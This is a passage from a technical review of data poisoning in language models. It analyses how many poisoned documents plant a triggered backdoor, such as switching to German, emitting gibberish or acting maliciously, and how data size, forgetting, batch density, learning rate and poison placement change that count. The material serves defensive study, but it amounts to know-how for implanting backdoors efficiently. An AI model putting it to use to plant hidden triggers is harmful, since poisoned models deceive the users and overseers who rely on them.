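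P(θ − t − g)² + at² + cg²

where a is much smaller than c. The cheapest solution credits almost everything to the task. The researchers then test the model on ordinary chat, where nobody asks for lists of numbers, and the behaviour doesn't appear. What little there is comes from the trigger's share, which is always below a/(a + c). With the values the researchers chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, that is about 3%.

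Now add C clean examples. They contain the task but neither the trigger nor the behaviour, so any credit to the task produces an error on every one of them. This adds a term qCt², where q runs from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for a perfect match. The cost of crediting the task has gone up from a to a + qC, while the cost of crediting the trigger is still c. At the minimum, P(θ − t − g), (a + qC)t and cg are all equal, and solving for the trigger's share gives

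g/θ = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qC)).

With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the trigger's share is 3%. Adding 5,000 perfectly matched clean examples raises it to 63%, and adding 100,000 raises it to 76%. Unrelated data has a q of zero, so adding it leaves the share at 3%. The formula also accounts for a minimum poison count, because the share can't exceed 1/(1 + c/P) however much clean data is added. That limit is 77% for 5,000 poisoned examples and 25% for 500.

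Clarke and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring the internal activity of two of the German models, and the results roughly fit it. In the model trained only on poison, the activity had moved slightly towards the pattern for German on all prompts, though about twice as far on those with the name. In the model trained on the mixture, it had moved six times as far on prompts with the name and hardly at all on the others.

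Some results do not fit the regression model, which the researchers call a simplified hypothesis. According to the model, poison alone should never be enough to teach a backdoor, but Gemma began to learn the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data and learned it completely from 200,000. The model also predicts that, for a training set of fixed size with perfectly matched clean data, the effect is strongest when half the data is poisoned, but in the German experiment it peaked at around a third.

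The formula helps reconcile the experiments. The SilentCall team tested their agents on the same kind of task they had trained them on, so agents that linked the malicious behavior to the task instead of the trigger also acted maliciously on ordinary prompts. Clarke and colleagues tested theirs on a different task, where the same mistake looked like a failed attack. The formula can also explain why the number of poisoned examples needed is sometimes nearly constant. Once there is plenty of matching clean data, the term c/(a + qC) almost vanishes, and the trigger's share depends almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. This may already have been true of the smallest training set in the GPT-3.5 language-switching runs, which included around 900 English answers to questions without the trigger. Pretraining data contains far more text without the trigger, but nobody has tested whether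 that text provides the same contrast.

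## Why a rare trigger can be learned from a fixed number of examples

Clarke and colleagues' regression model relies on clean examples that closely resemble the poisoned ones. A simpler explanation for why the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant doesn't require such examples. Clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so adding more of them neither teaches the model what follows the trigger nor corrects what the poisoned documents teach.

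This fits the pretraining results well, but it is still a hypothesis. A direct test would plant the same backdoor with several triggers, some rare in clean text and some common. Souly and colleagues did not vary how common the trigger was. A very simple model makes it easier to see what the hypothesis predicts and where it could fail.

### A model with one weight

Suppose a single number w measures how strongly the trigger pushes a language model towards the planted behaviour. The probability of the behaviour after the trigger is

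p = 1 / (1 + e^(b − w))

where b reflects how unlikely the behaviour was before any poisoning. Each poisoned document raises w by s × (1 − p), which is how ordinary training would adjust such a weight. The steps are almost equal while the behaviour is improbable and become smaller once the model has learned it. Clean documents lack the trigger and leave w alone.

The behaviour becomes more likely than not after roughly b/s poisoned documents, whatever the size of the training set. For illustration, if b = 15 and s = 0.1, the probability is below 1% after 100 poisoned documents, 50% after 160 and 89% after 250. Attack success looks like a threshold even though the weight grows steadily, because the probability stays close to zero during the early steps.

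The model also predicts that learning curves for different training sets should line up when plotted against the number of poisoned documents seen, as they roughly did in pretraining.

### Adding forgetting

Training on clean documents changes the parameters that link the trigger to the behaviour, even when those documents don't mention the trigger. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened their German backdoor. To model this weakening, we can assume that w loses the same small fraction of its value at every clean training step. The retention time, τ, is the number of clean tokens after which 37% of w is left.

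If P poisoned documents are evenly spaced through D tokens, the gap between them is g = D/P. Treating the steps as equal, the weight just after the last poisoned document is

w = s × (1 − e^(−D/τ)) / (1 − e^(−g/τ)).

When the training run is short compared with the retention time, the weight is close to sP, so only the number of poisoned documents matters. When the run is much longer than the retention time, the weight levels off at about sτ/g. The effect of early poisoned documents has faded by then, so the result depends on the gap between poisoned documents, and therefore on the poison rate. The table shows how forgetting affects a backdoor that would otherwise need 150 poisoned documents.

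| Length of training, in retention times | Poisoned documents needed | Documents needed per retention time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 160 | about 1,600 |
| 0.5 | about 190 | about 380 |
| 1 | about 240 | about 240 |
| 3 | about 470 | about 160 |
| 10 | about 1,500 | about 150 |

The required number of poisoned examples is nearly constant at the top of the table and proportional to the amount of training data at the bottom. If the gap between poisoned examples is as long as the retention time, the weight never exceeds 1.6 steps, and further training at that spacing cannot produce the backdoor. The required number stops being constant at much shorter gaps, since a backdoor that needs 150 steps fails if the gap is longer than about 1/150 of the retention time.

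The one-weight model fits the pretraining runs only if retention lasts on the order of 100 billion tokens or more. In the 13-billion-parameter model, perplexity began to climb after nearly the same number of poisoned documents whether there were 250 or 500 in total, although the gaps between them were about 1 billion tokens with 250 and half that with 500. Suppose the climb began at 125 documents with the longer gaps. If retention lasted 50 billion tokens, the climb should have begun at about 60 documents with the shorter gaps, and the curves would have been clearly separate. With a retention time of 200 billion tokens, it should have begun at about 105, a difference that would be hard to notice.

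The threshold count is still uncertain for the longest training runs. If an 8-billion-parameter model had a retention time of 200 billion tokens, training it on 15 trillion tokens would raise the threshold count about 75-fold, but nobody knows whether its retention time is close to that.

### Memorized passages and rare facts

Research on how language models memorize training data offers an independent check, because a passage or fact that appears a few times in a large corpus is similar to a backdoor in that both are rare in the training data.

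*Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022) credits Nicholas Carlini and colleagues with showing that memorization in finished models depends on model size, the number of copies in the training data and prompt length. Tirumala and colleagues tracked memorization during training, in models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models memorized text after fewer exposures and forgot less of it. In one experiment, a small model memorized the training texts faster when each began with a unique identifier. Part of the gain came from adding the identifiers to the model's vocabulary, but putting them in front of the texts brought a further gain. A rare trigger may help in a similar way, by giving the model something distinctive to attach the behaviour to.

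Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, observed both parts of the one-weight model. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an open model, and inserted passages about invented people and events, up to ten times each at intervals of 100 training steps. After each exposure, the model assigned the facts a higher probability, and this gain partly faded before the next exposure. The immediate effect of an exposure was about the same whether the model had already trained on 170 billion, 500 billion or 1.5 trillion tokens. Similarly, the amount of clean text the model had seen beforehand made little difference to Souly and colleagues' German backdoor.

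Each tenfold increase in elapsed steps removed about the same share of the original gain, so forgetting was fast at first and then slowed. This differs from the simple exponential curve assumed above. In the one-weight model, a curve like this makes the threshold count rise slowly as training gets longer, until the run is long enough for old gains to vanish. After that, the threshold again grows in proportion to the data.

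Chang and colleagues concluded that there must be a "learnability threshold", a gap between exposures beyond which a model never learns a fact, however long it trains. They inferred this by extending their forgetting curves to zero and did not train a model with gaps that long.

A newer experiment, *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to testing dilution. The researchers trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted the same book passages, biographies and test questions into both corpora, with 1 to 256 copies of each. For a given number of copies, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less on nearly every measure. When the researchers inserted the text only during the first quarter of a 1-billion-parameter model's training, the finished model had not retained it.

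The strongest evidence against treating a constant count as a general law comes from Wei and colleagues, who increased the data fivefold without changing the model. The number of copies required clearly grew, but two corpus sizes are too few to tell whether it grows in proportion to the data or more slowly. Souly and colleagues mostly enlarged the model and the data together. The 8-billion-parameter models also memorized text from fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter ones, so faster learning in larger models could be hiding a dilution effect in the poisoning results. The poisoning runs at a fixed model size were too coarse to rule this out.

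### Competition for capacity

Clean data can interfere in ways other than causing forgetting. A model has limited room to store information, so it may store more useful facts instead of rare ones. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with web text and found a sharp cut-off in the share of biographies needed for learning. When biographies made up 20% of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of them even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. When the share was large enough, it learned them rapidly, so the number of exposures did not determine the outcome.

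Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing what a unit of capacity is worth in different uses. Suppose the error on web text falls with model capacity M as A/M^α. One more unit of capacity then reduces that error by αA/M^(α+1). Using the unit to store part of a fact reduces the average error in proportion to f, the fact's frequency in the training data. An ideal learner stores the fact only if f is high enough, which gives a threshold frequency

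f ∝ 1/M^(α+1).

The theory predicted an exponent of about 1.28, and the researchers measured 1.15.

This mechanism would also keep the number of exposures needed nearly constant under compute-optimal training. That number is the threshold frequency times the amount of data. If data grows in proportion to model size M, the number changes as M^(1 − 1.15), or M^(−0.15). Between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, it would fall by a little over a third. Over the same range, there was a drop of roughly that size in the number of poisoned documents the models saw before perplexity began to rise.

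However, the runs at a fixed model size rule out this explanation for the gibberish backdoor. A frequency threshold would mean a fixed minimum poison rate for a given model, but in those runs the attack failed at one rate and succeeded at a lower one.

A backdoor probably avoids the competition for model capacity because it needs so little. The gibberish backdoor is one association that helps to predict hundreds of tokens in every poisoned document, whereas thousands of biographies contain thousands of unrelated facts, each of which helps to predict only a few tokens.

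Measurements of capacity suggest that models have ample room to store the poisoned examples. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) trained models on random data, which can only be memorized, and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. On that estimate, a model with 600 million parameters can hold about 2.2 billion bits. Storing all the gibberish in 250 poisoned documents word for word would take roughly 3 million bits, or 0.1% of that capacity, and the backdoor doesn't require word-for-word storage. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) also found that capacity grows about linearly with model size, but measured only about 0.8 bits per parameter in a different setup. Even at that lower figure, the gibberish would take up less than 1% of the model's capacity.

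Compute-optimal training is a special case because models of every size have the same capacity per training token. At 20 tokens per parameter, the measured capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter comes to 0.18 bits per training token. At 1,900 tokens per parameter, it comes to about 0.002 bits. If competition for capacity does affect some kinds of poison, the effect should be most visible in small models trained on very large amounts of text.

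### A backdoor has to work on new prompts

A model can memorize a passage by storing its exact words. Learning a backdoor is different because the backdoor must work when the trigger appears in a prompt the model has never seen.

Memorization often doesn't carry over to other examples. Wei and colleagues added questions and answers from standard tests to models' training data. The models began to memorize some of them after seeing a single copy, but mostly got no better at other questions from the same tests. On one test of commonsense reasoning, models that had memorized questions in one format did worse on the same questions in another format than on questions they had never seen.

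Models generalize better from varied examples. In tests by Chang and colleagues, models that had seen the same passage ten times did noticeably better on exact sentences from it than on rewordings. When the models had instead seen ten different paraphrases, this difference almost disappeared, and they mostly forgot the facts more slowly. Wei and colleagues found that a model trained on paraphrased biographies could answer new questions about the people in them, although training on paraphrased test questions brought no such benefit.

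Each poisoned document in the pretraining experiments began with different ordinary text and ended with newly generated random tokens, so memorizing one document would not help the model predict the next. The documents shared only the trigger and the kind of text that followed it. Souly and colleagues tested the attack on fresh excerpts, so its success means that the models had learned a general rule.

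Variety could explain why 250 poisoned documents resisted dilution by clean data better than 250 copies of one passage would, since the model is trained on the same association in 250 different contexts. This explanation is plausible but untested. A test would compare varied and identical poisoned documents while changing the amount of clean data for both.

### Poison that competes with clean data

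The one-weight model gives a very different answer when clean documents do bear on the planted behaviour. Suppose an attacker wants to change a model's answer to a factual question without using a trigger. Each poisoned document about the question raises w by s × (1 − p), and each clean document about it lowers w by s × p. With P poisoned and C clean documents, the two forces balance when P(1 − p) = Cp, so

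p = P / (P + C).

If 1,000 poisoned documents and 99,000 clean ones answer the same question, the model gives the false answer 1% of the time. Doubling the clean documents roughly halves that. Success here depends on the proportion of poisoned documents, counting only those that address the question. An obscure question that hardly any clean document mentions could be almost as vulnerable as a rare trigger.

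General damage to a model's quality is the extreme case, because all the clean data works against it. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this in models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Their poisoned documents contained a trigger followed by gibberish or French, but they did not measure whether the backdoor worked. They compared each model's perplexity on clean text with that of an identical model trained without poison. The relative increase, Δ, approximately followed a power law in the poison rate ε:

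Δ ≈ C × ε^a

C is now a constant fitted to the results. The exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training length.

A fractional exponent is surprising because a smooth model would give exactly 2. At its best setting, a model sits at the bottom of a bowl-shaped error surface. A small amount of poison moves it by a distance proportional to ε, and near the bottom, error rises with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the error varies smoothly with the poison rate around a well-defined minimum, so something in the training of real models must break that assumption.

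In a simplified regression problem where rare, extreme examples carry much of the information, the damage from poisoning can grow as a fractional power of ε. A cut-off limits the influence of extreme examples. A high cut-off preserves more of the useful information but lets poison do more harm, and the best compromise between the two produces the fractional exponent. The exponent also depends on how much clean data there is for each thing the model has to learn. In one setting of the problem, the damage grows as ε^0.5 when clean data is scarce and as ε when it is plentiful.

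In this problem, each training example provides information about a single unknown quantity, and the difference comes from how many clean examples each quantity has. If a quantity has only a few, one poisoned example can throw the estimate far off, and the poison rate only determines how many quantities are affected. If every quantity has many, the clean examples dilute the poison. A backdoor trigger that never occurs in clean text is like a quantity with no clean examples.

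The theorem and the regression results are proved, but the power law is a fit to measurements, and its link to the proved results is conjectural. Halder and colleagues suggest that stopping training after a finite time has the same effect in a language model as the cut-off does in the regression problem, but this depends on assumptions about the error surface that they only partly checked.

A fixed number of poisoned documents makes up a smaller share of a larger corpus, so general damage should decrease as the corpus grows. When training data grows from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens, the poison rate falls about 22-fold. If nothing else changed, the damage would fall by a factor of about 5 with an exponent of 0.5, 22 with an exponent of 1, and 470 with an exponent of 2. These factors are only rough guides because C also varied with model size. Halder and colleagues used higher poison rates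 than most backdoor studies and caution that the law may not extend to very low rates.

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), a theoretical analysis of backdoors in simple linear classifiers, finds that accuracy on clean inputs depends on one quantity and the attack's success on another. A backdoor can therefore remain just as effective while its effect on ordinary performance becomes too small to measure.

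### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

A well-known theoretical conjecture seems to contradict the claim that a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough whatever the size of the training set. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose that if the most efficient possible learner needs n clean examples to predict the right answer for a particular input, no defence can tolerate more than on the order of N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. If n is 1,000, the limit is around 1,000 poisoned examples in a training set of one million and around 10,000 in one of ten million.

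The number of poisoned examples a defender can tolerate grows with the training set because more data lets the defender train more models and take their majority answer. If the training set has N examples and a model needs n of them to learn the task, the defender can divide the set into N/n groups and train a separate model on each. Each poisoned example lands in one group and can corrupt at most one vote, so the attacker has to corrupt about half the groups. Tolerating N/n or more poisoned examples is hard because a random sample of n examples then contains at least one poisoned example on average, which makes it hard to find enough clean data to learn from.

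Wang and colleagues proved the relationship for three idealised classification problems, but in general it remains a conjecture. It also assumes an attacker who can delete clean examples as well as add poisoned ones.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* is about attacks on a single chosen input, so it is a poor guide to how much poisoning can damage a model's predictions overall. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that adding up the results for separate inputs overestimates the overall damage, because one set of poisoned examples may not be able to make many different predictions wrong at once.

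The conjecture is compatible with the pretraining results because it describes the best possible defence, while ordinary pretraining involves no voting between models. A single model trained on all the data may fail with far fewer than N/n poisoned documents. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier theoretical result that poisoning is defendable if the number of poisoned examples grows more slowly than the training set, as it does when that number is fixed. Larger datasets may therefore offer developers a protection that standard training doesn't use. The drawback of voting for a language model is that each voting model would learn from only a fraction of the text.

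Even this protection depends on what a learner can infer about the trigger from clean data. In one of the three problems, every input has its own unrelated answer, so a learner can only memorize. It can then tolerate about as many poisoned examples of an input as there are clean examples of it, and a larger dataset gives no protection for an input that never appears in clean data. A learner that ignores unfamiliar strings is better protected, because it can work out the right answer to a triggered prompt from clean prompts without the trigger. Language models ignore most strange strings, but they can evidently learn an exception from a few hundred poisoned documents.

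## How order, batch composition and learning rate change the count

A poisoned document changes a model through a parameter update, so its effect depends on the size of that update, the other documents in the same batch and the training that follows. Souly and colleagues tested all three factors in experiments smaller than their main one. Some of the changes raised the number of poisoned documents needed four- or fivefold, which was a larger effect than that of using a hundred times as much clean data.

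### Batches, gradient steps and the learning rate

Training software does not adjust the model after every document. It takes a group of documents, called a batch, and works out for each one the direction in which the parameters should move to make its text more probable. It then moves the parameters a short way in the average direction. This move is a gradient step, and the learning rate sets its length. In the simplest form of training,

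change in parameters = η × (g₁ + … + g_B) / B

where η is the learning rate, B is the number of examples in the batch and g₁ to g_B are the directions for the individual examples.

Ten poisoned examples in one batch have a different effect in practice from one example in each of ten batches, although the formula gives them the same total weight. The software works out all the directions in a batch from the same parameter values, so the tenth example cannot build on what the model learned from the first nine. Most developers also use an optimizer such as Adam, which partly evens out the length of the steps, so a batch full of poison may not move the model much further than a batch with a little.

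### Packing poison into fewer batches

To test batch composition, Souly and colleagues again used Pythia and the German backdoor. They poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the 1,024 sequences in each poisoned batch, and trained on a poisoned batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step. For a given percentage, the number of poisoned sequences needed to implant the backdoor was the same at all three frequencies.

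The denser the batches, the more poisoned sequences the model needed. The paper's charts show this, although its introduction describes the effect of density as minimal. Models with denser batches needed only slightly fewer training steps. A batch at 50% density contains 512 poisoned sequences and a batch at 10% about 102, so if the number of steps hardly falls, the count rises almost fivefold.

Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poison, and that packing the poison into fewer batches uses it up in fewer steps. The amount of poison in each step also matters, so this can't be the whole explanation. Four steps were enough with fully poisoned batches, while the main experiment's 250 gibberish documents, nearly all in separate batches, took up to 250 steps. Packing probably explains some of the gap between the 4,096 German sequences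 and those 250 documents.

Poisoned documents scattered through a pretraining corpus would almost never make up a large share of any batch. At Pythia's batch size of about 2.1 million tokens, the largest training set, with 260 billion tokens, fills about 124,000 batches. If 250 poisoned documents are spread across them at random, the expected number of pairs that share a batch is about 0.25. In the 12-billion-token set, it is about five. A density of 10% would require about a hundred poisoned documents in the same batch. But fine-tuning batches are small, and one poisoned example in a batch of 32 is already a density of 3%.

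### The size of the batch

Results on the effect of batch size conflict. In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three small models that summarize computer code. With 10 poisoned examples among 10,000, the average attack success rate fell from over 80% at a batch size of 1 to under 5% at 32.

The learning rate apparently stayed the same, so the larger batch meant 1/32 as many steps, and each poisoned example had 1/32 of the weight in its step. The models' ordinary summaries also got worse at the larger batch sizes, drastically so for one model. Part of the protection therefore came from the models learning less overall, which a developer would normally correct by raising the learning rate.

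In pretraining, larger batches seem to help models retain rare material. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128 in their experiments on invented facts, each exposure had a larger immediate effect, but the models forgot faster. The estimated number of training tokens before a model forgot a fact fell by a factor of dozens. Much of that drop occurred because the same number of tokens now took 16 times as many training steps.

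In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on equal amounts of text with batches of 0.5 to 2 million tokens. The models trained with larger batches memorized more of the passages that appeared more than 32 times. Small batches plausibly make poisoning more effective in a short fine-tuning run, where the model has little time to forget, and less effective in a long pretraining run. However, neither pretraining experiment included a backdoor.

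Developers who fine-tune often go through the same data several times, which exposes the model to the poison more often without adding poisoned examples. This repetition can make up for a shortage of poisoned examples, but apparently only up to a point. With only five poisoned examples in 10,000, two of the code models showed practically no backdoor during the first three passes but developed one later. The third model, with a fixed trigger, reached over 90% success by the fourth pass and then dropped to about 25% by the tenth. Wang, Yang and colleagues suspect that it had memorized the five examples whole and no longer recognized the trigger in new code.

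### The learning rate

The learning rate had the clearest measured effect of everything Souly and colleagues varied. OpenAI's fine-tuning service lets customers scale its default learning rate with a multiplier. The team planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo using training sets of 1,000 examples. Twenty poisoned examples were enough for more than 80% success at a multiplier of 16, but it took 90 at a multiplier of 1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also needed more poisoned examples at lower rates.

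A sixteenfold cut in the learning rate thus raised the count 4.5-fold, close to the square root of 16. In the one-weight model of the previous section, each poisoned example moves the weight in proportion to the learning rate, so the count should have risen sixteenfold, to 320. Slower forgetting at low rates might explain some of the difference. The team tested counts only in steps of ten and did not know the default rate, so these two endpoints do not establish a square-root law.

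### Early, late or evenly spread

During pretraining, developers usually raise the learning rate quickly and then lower it gradually, so a test of early against late poison has to separate the effects of the learning rate and the amount of clean text the model has already seen. In the Pythia test where about four fully poisoned batches were enough for every snapshot, Souly and colleagues trained all three snapshots at the lowest rate in the original schedule, so only the amount of earlier clean text differed, by a factor of four.

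When the researchers restored each snapshot's own learning rate, the number of batches was again about the same, though results for the earliest snapshot were noisier. This seems to conflict with the GPT-3.5 result, but counting in whole batches of 1,024 sequences could miss a sizable difference.

Position mattered more in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 or 10,000 examples at a constant learning rate and put the poisoned examples at the start, at the end or evenly throughout. Spreading them evenly worked best. Putting them at the end worked about as well with 100 or more poisoned examples, but had no effect with 20.

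The paper gives conflicting accounts of poison placed at the start of training. The appendix text reports that 20 examples are enough, but a caption beside it describes poison at the start as mostly ineffective. The caption fits better with the paper's finding that later clean fine-tuning erodes the backdoor. Both statements could be true if 20 examples sometimes left a weak backdoor and larger numbers added little, but they do not establish a reliable count for early poison.

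The researchers have no good explanation for why 20 poisoned examples failed when placed at the end. They suspect that the clean fine-tuning beforehand makes the backdoor harder to learn, and they found that fewer poisoned examples were needed at the end of the 1,000-example set than the 10,000-example one. If they are right, clean data raised the number of poisoned examples needed, an effect the Pythia snapshots did not show. One difference is that Pythia continued training on the same kind of text, whereas Llama had just switched to a new kind.

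The number of gradient steps may also have mattered. Each poisoned example came with a harmful request that the model refused, so a block of 20 poisoned examples was 40 examples long and took two steps at a batch size of 32. The same 20 spread through 10,000 examples would mostly have fallen in separate steps. This could explain why a block at the end did worse than evenly spread poison, but a block at the start also took only two steps.

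Momentum might explain why poison at the start of training has a different effect from poison at the end. Most optimizers carry part of each step's direction into the following steps, and Chang and colleagues observed that a new fact's probability keeps rising for several steps after the model trains on it. If training stops right after the poison, that rise is cut short. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it would not account for the difference between the 1,000-example and 10,000-example sets.

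### Why a falling learning rate weakens late poison

If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, a poisoned example near the end of training produces only a tiny weight update. If 100 poisoned examples and their 100 matching refusals come at the end of a set of 10,000, they occupy the last 2% of training, where the learning rate averages 1% of its starting value. For examples spread evenly through training, the average is 50%. When Souly and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with this schedule, poison at the end was ineffective, while evenly spread poison worked about as well as before.

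When the learning rate decays, poison seen early in training produces larger weight updates, but its effect has longer to fade. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured both effects with ordinary documents. They repeated the final 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open 1-billion-parameter model, with thousands of documents inserted. They compared this run with the original, which used the same data in the same order without the insertions. The learning rate fell linearly to zero over 23,852 steps.

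| When the model saw the document | Peak rise in the probability of a typical token | Share of the peak left at the end | Rise left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 4,000 | about 9% | 21% | about 1.8% |
| After step 20,000 | about 2% | 82% | about 1.8% |

The two effects almost exactly cancel, so early documents left as much of a trace in the finished model as late ones, even though the model does forget. Banaei and colleagues caution that the cancellation is specific to this schedule, and that their measured peaks are too low because they saved the model only every 1,000 steps. They also inserted some documents up to 32 times and found that the final effect grew in proportion to the number of copies, which matches the one-weight model's assumption for its early steps.

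In the pretraining runs of Wei and colleagues, however, models memorized text that appeared only in the last quarter of training better than text spread over the whole run.

Developers who save their best data for the end of training, a practice often called mid-training, face the same trade-off. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares a schedule that lowers the learning rate gradually throughout training with one that holds it steady and drops it late. Adding extra curated data in the last 10% of training improved test scores under the late drop but slightly lowered them under the gradual decline, possibly because the learning rate was already too low by then. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also reports that putting the target data last hurt performance under a gradual decline. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026)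 derives the same pattern in a simplified mathematical model, where the end is the best place for high-quality data if the learning rate is constant but may not be if the rate falls steeply.

None of these studies used poisoned data. If a backdoor behaves like other data introduced late in training, a poisoned document in a mid-training source would have more effect if the learning rate is still high when that source is introduced, and less if the rate is already close to zero.

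### Clean training after the poison

Souly and colleagues also measured how long the German backdoor survives ordinary clean training, as opposed to training meant to correct the behaviour. After the attack on Pythia had reached nearly 100% success, they trained on clean text for at least another 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens, and the success rate declined slowly. In a separate test, they trained the snapshot from near the end of pretraining on five fully poisoned batches, and the backdoor still worked to some extent after almost 1,000 clean steps. The decline was roughly logarithmic, like the forgetting of facts that Chang and colleagues measured.

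Clean training also made this backdoor more precise. Right after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to strings that resembled the trigger. It soon stopped doing this, but the backdoor remained, so poison from earlier in training may be harder to notice.

Attack success declined much more steeply in fine-tuning. When the poisoned examples came first, a further 100,000 clean examples brought Llama's attack success rate to nearly zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. (The paper equates 100,000 examples with 32,000 steps, but at its stated batch size of 32 they take about 3,100.) The two rates of decline aren't directly comparable, because the fine-tuning backdoor concerned harmful requests rather than German.

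The learning rate probably explains part of the contrast, since the Pythia test on the late snapshot took place when the rate was near its lowest and each clean step overwrote little. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022) found this effect in image classifiers, which forgot examples much more slowly when they saw them just before a tenfold cut in the learning rate. Weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at every step, also affects forgetting. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) found that raising it made a language model forget repeated test questions faster, although models forget without it too.

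The content of the clean data may also matter. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) traced the forgetting of duplicated passages in Pythia to other training data that moved the parameters in a conflicting direction. Text without the trigger may conflict only weakly with a backdoor, which would fit the slow decline in pretraining.

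The steep decline in fine-tuning is harder to reconcile with the earlier finding that a few dozen evenly spread examples work almost as well among 100,000 clean ones as among 1,000. If 100,000 clean examples erase a backdoor, most of the early poison in the largest set should have had no lasting effect. Perhaps a backdoor that forms over many separate steps lasts longer than one formed in a short, dense block. In the Pythia runs, the backdoor did decline differently under each of three arrangements of the poison, but Souly and colleagues considered three cases too few to support a general rule.

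### Which factors move the count most

The table puts the measured shifts side by side, with the effect of clean data for comparison.

| What changed | Model | Effect on the poison count |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times more clean data, poison evenly spread | GPT-3.5-turbo | stayed between 50 and 90 |
| Learning rate 16 times lower | GPT-3.5-turbo | rose from 20 to 90 |
| Density in poisoned batches raised from 10% to 50% | Pythia | rose, by up to about fivefold |
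| Four times more clean training before the poison | Pythia | no visible change |
| Poison moved to the end, constant learning rate | Llama-3.1-8B | 20 no longer enough, 100 enough |
| Poison moved to the end, falling learning rate | Llama-3.1-8B | attack ineffective at the counts tested |

Poison scattered at random through a corpus is spread roughly evenly across batches and over the course of training, so the learning rate is the main remaining setting that could change the count between training runs. The pretraining experiments did not vary the learning rate independently of model size, so the size of its effect in pretraining is unknown.

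## Whether larger models need fewer poisoned examples

The near-constant number of poisoned examples needed does not show whether model size matters, because larger models are also trained on more clean data, and their faster learning may be offsetting it. Separating the two effects requires varying model size while holding the data fixed. Researchers have mostly done this in fine-tuning, where larger models usually pick up planted behaviour more readily. But there are clear exceptions, and the way researchers score the behaviour may exaggerate the trend.

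### Two exponents behind one flat line

Suppose the threshold count P* follows

P* = k × D^a × N^(−b)

where D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of parameters and k is a constant for the particular attack. The exponent a describes how strongly extra data raises the threshold, and b how strongly extra parameters lower it. With a = 0.5, four times as much data doubles the threshold. With b = 0.5, a model four times as large halves it.

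Under compute-optimal training, D is about 20 × N, so the threshold changes as N^(a − b). A threshold that stays constant across model sizes therefore shows only that a and b are roughly equal. They could both be 0 or both be 0.5, and the difference matters for small models trained on far more text than usual. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1,900 tokens per parameter instead of 20, the threshold stays the same if both exponents are 0 but rises nearly tenfold if both are 0.5.

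Souly and colleagues kept model size fixed when they halved and doubled the training data, so the limit of about 0.66 from those runs applies only to a. Values of 0 and 0.5 are both within that limit.

The same runs also provide an almost direct test of b. The 600-million-parameter model with double data trained on 24 billion tokens and the 2-billion-parameter model with half data trained on 20 billion, so the second model is more than three times as large but trained on nearly the same amount of text. In both models, 100 poisoned documents failed and 250 worked. The larger model's threshold was therefore at least 40% of the smaller one's, which puts b below about 0.76.

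If one power law covers all eight pairs of model and training set, combining them narrows the range further. If a is 0, b can't exceed about 0.3. If a is 0.5, b must lie between about 0.3 and 0.7. The pretraining runs are consistent with both b = 0 and b = 0.7. For the same training set, a model ten times as large would need just as many poisoned documents if b is 0, but only a fifth as many if b is 0.7.

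### One hundred examples at three sizes

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence on the effect of model size in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. They fine-tuned Tk-Instruct models, which follow written task instructions, at sizes from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. Every model trained on roughly 5,000 examples, including 100 poisoned ones.

The poisoned examples trained the models to treat any text that mentioned a certain film character as positive. The researchers then inserted the character's name into negative texts from 13 tasks that were absent from training, and counted how often each model labelled the texts positive. The 3-billion-parameter model made this mistake nearly 100% of the time, more than twice as often as the smallest model, so the 11-billion-parameter model could hardly do worse. Larger models also needed fewer passes through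 the data to reach a given error rate.

The trend was similar when the poisoned examples had correct labels, which makes them harder for a human checker to spot. This attack caused error rates of up to 55.6%, but only 24.8% in the smallest model.

A second attack in the same paper gave the opposite result. It was meant to make the models fail at any task, such as translation or summarizing, when the name appeared. Average scores on unseen tasks fell by 36.9 points in the 770-million-parameter model and by 25.0 points in the 11-billion-parameter one. The smaller drop is more striking because larger models usually start from higher scores and so can lose more points. However, the drop varied widely between runs when the researchers spread the poison over 18 training tasks, from 8.0 to 43.5 points, although with 36 tasks it stayed between 42.9 and 46.0.

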